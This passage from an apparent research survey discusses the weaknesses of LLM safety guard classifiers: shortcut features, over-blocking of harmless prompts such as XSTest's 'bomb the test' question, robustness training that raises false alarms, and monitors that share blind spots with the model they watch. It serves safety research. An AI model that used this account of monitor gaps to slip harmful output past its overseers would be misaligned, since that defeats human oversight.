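Better learning does not remove the shortcut, because the shortcut is correct for nearly every training example. Even a filter that exactly matched the ideal posterior for those data would have it. Removing it requires changing the data. Another dataset, Aegis2, adds 5,200 safe replies that do more than refuse, such as by explaining the danger or suggesting an alternative. This gives a guard a wider range of harmless replies to learn from.

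Safety classifiers also make the opposite error, flagging harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones. The XSTest test set includes the question "How can I not bomb the test at school?", which is about failing an exam. A filter that had learned only that "bomb" is more common in harmful prompts would flag it. Good guards now handle most such cases. The guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. But none of the ten guards that Young tested in 2025 had both few missed harms and few false alarms.

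Robust training can increase false alarms, depending on how developers do it. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026), a text guard with plain adversarial training flagged 12.6% to 14.9% of ordinary harmless content, compared with 5.2% to 5.3% for the paper's own training method. The plainly trained guard also caught far more harmful content at the same threshold (about 84% against 47%), so much of the difference may come from where the threshold fell. On two other sets of harmless prompts, designed to look suspicious, the plainly trained guard flagged about 9% of one and less than 1% of the other. These results show that safety classifiers can over-block, but they do not isolate how much of the over-blocking robustness causes.

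A classifier may also share blind spots with the model it monitors. An activation probe cannot distinguish dangerous requests from routine ones if the main model does not represent the difference, just as the features of the network trained on planes, cats and trucks could barely reveal the dogs. A separate filter avoids that limitation, but it may have the same gaps if it was trained on text generated by a similar language model.

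There is little direct evidence on how often this happens, but it greatly affects how much protection a monitor adds. Suppose the main model wrongly complies with 10% of harmful requests and the monitor misses 10% of harmful requests. If the errors are independent, 1% of harmful requests get through. If the monitor misses exactly the requests that the model complies with, 10% get through, the same as with no monitor.
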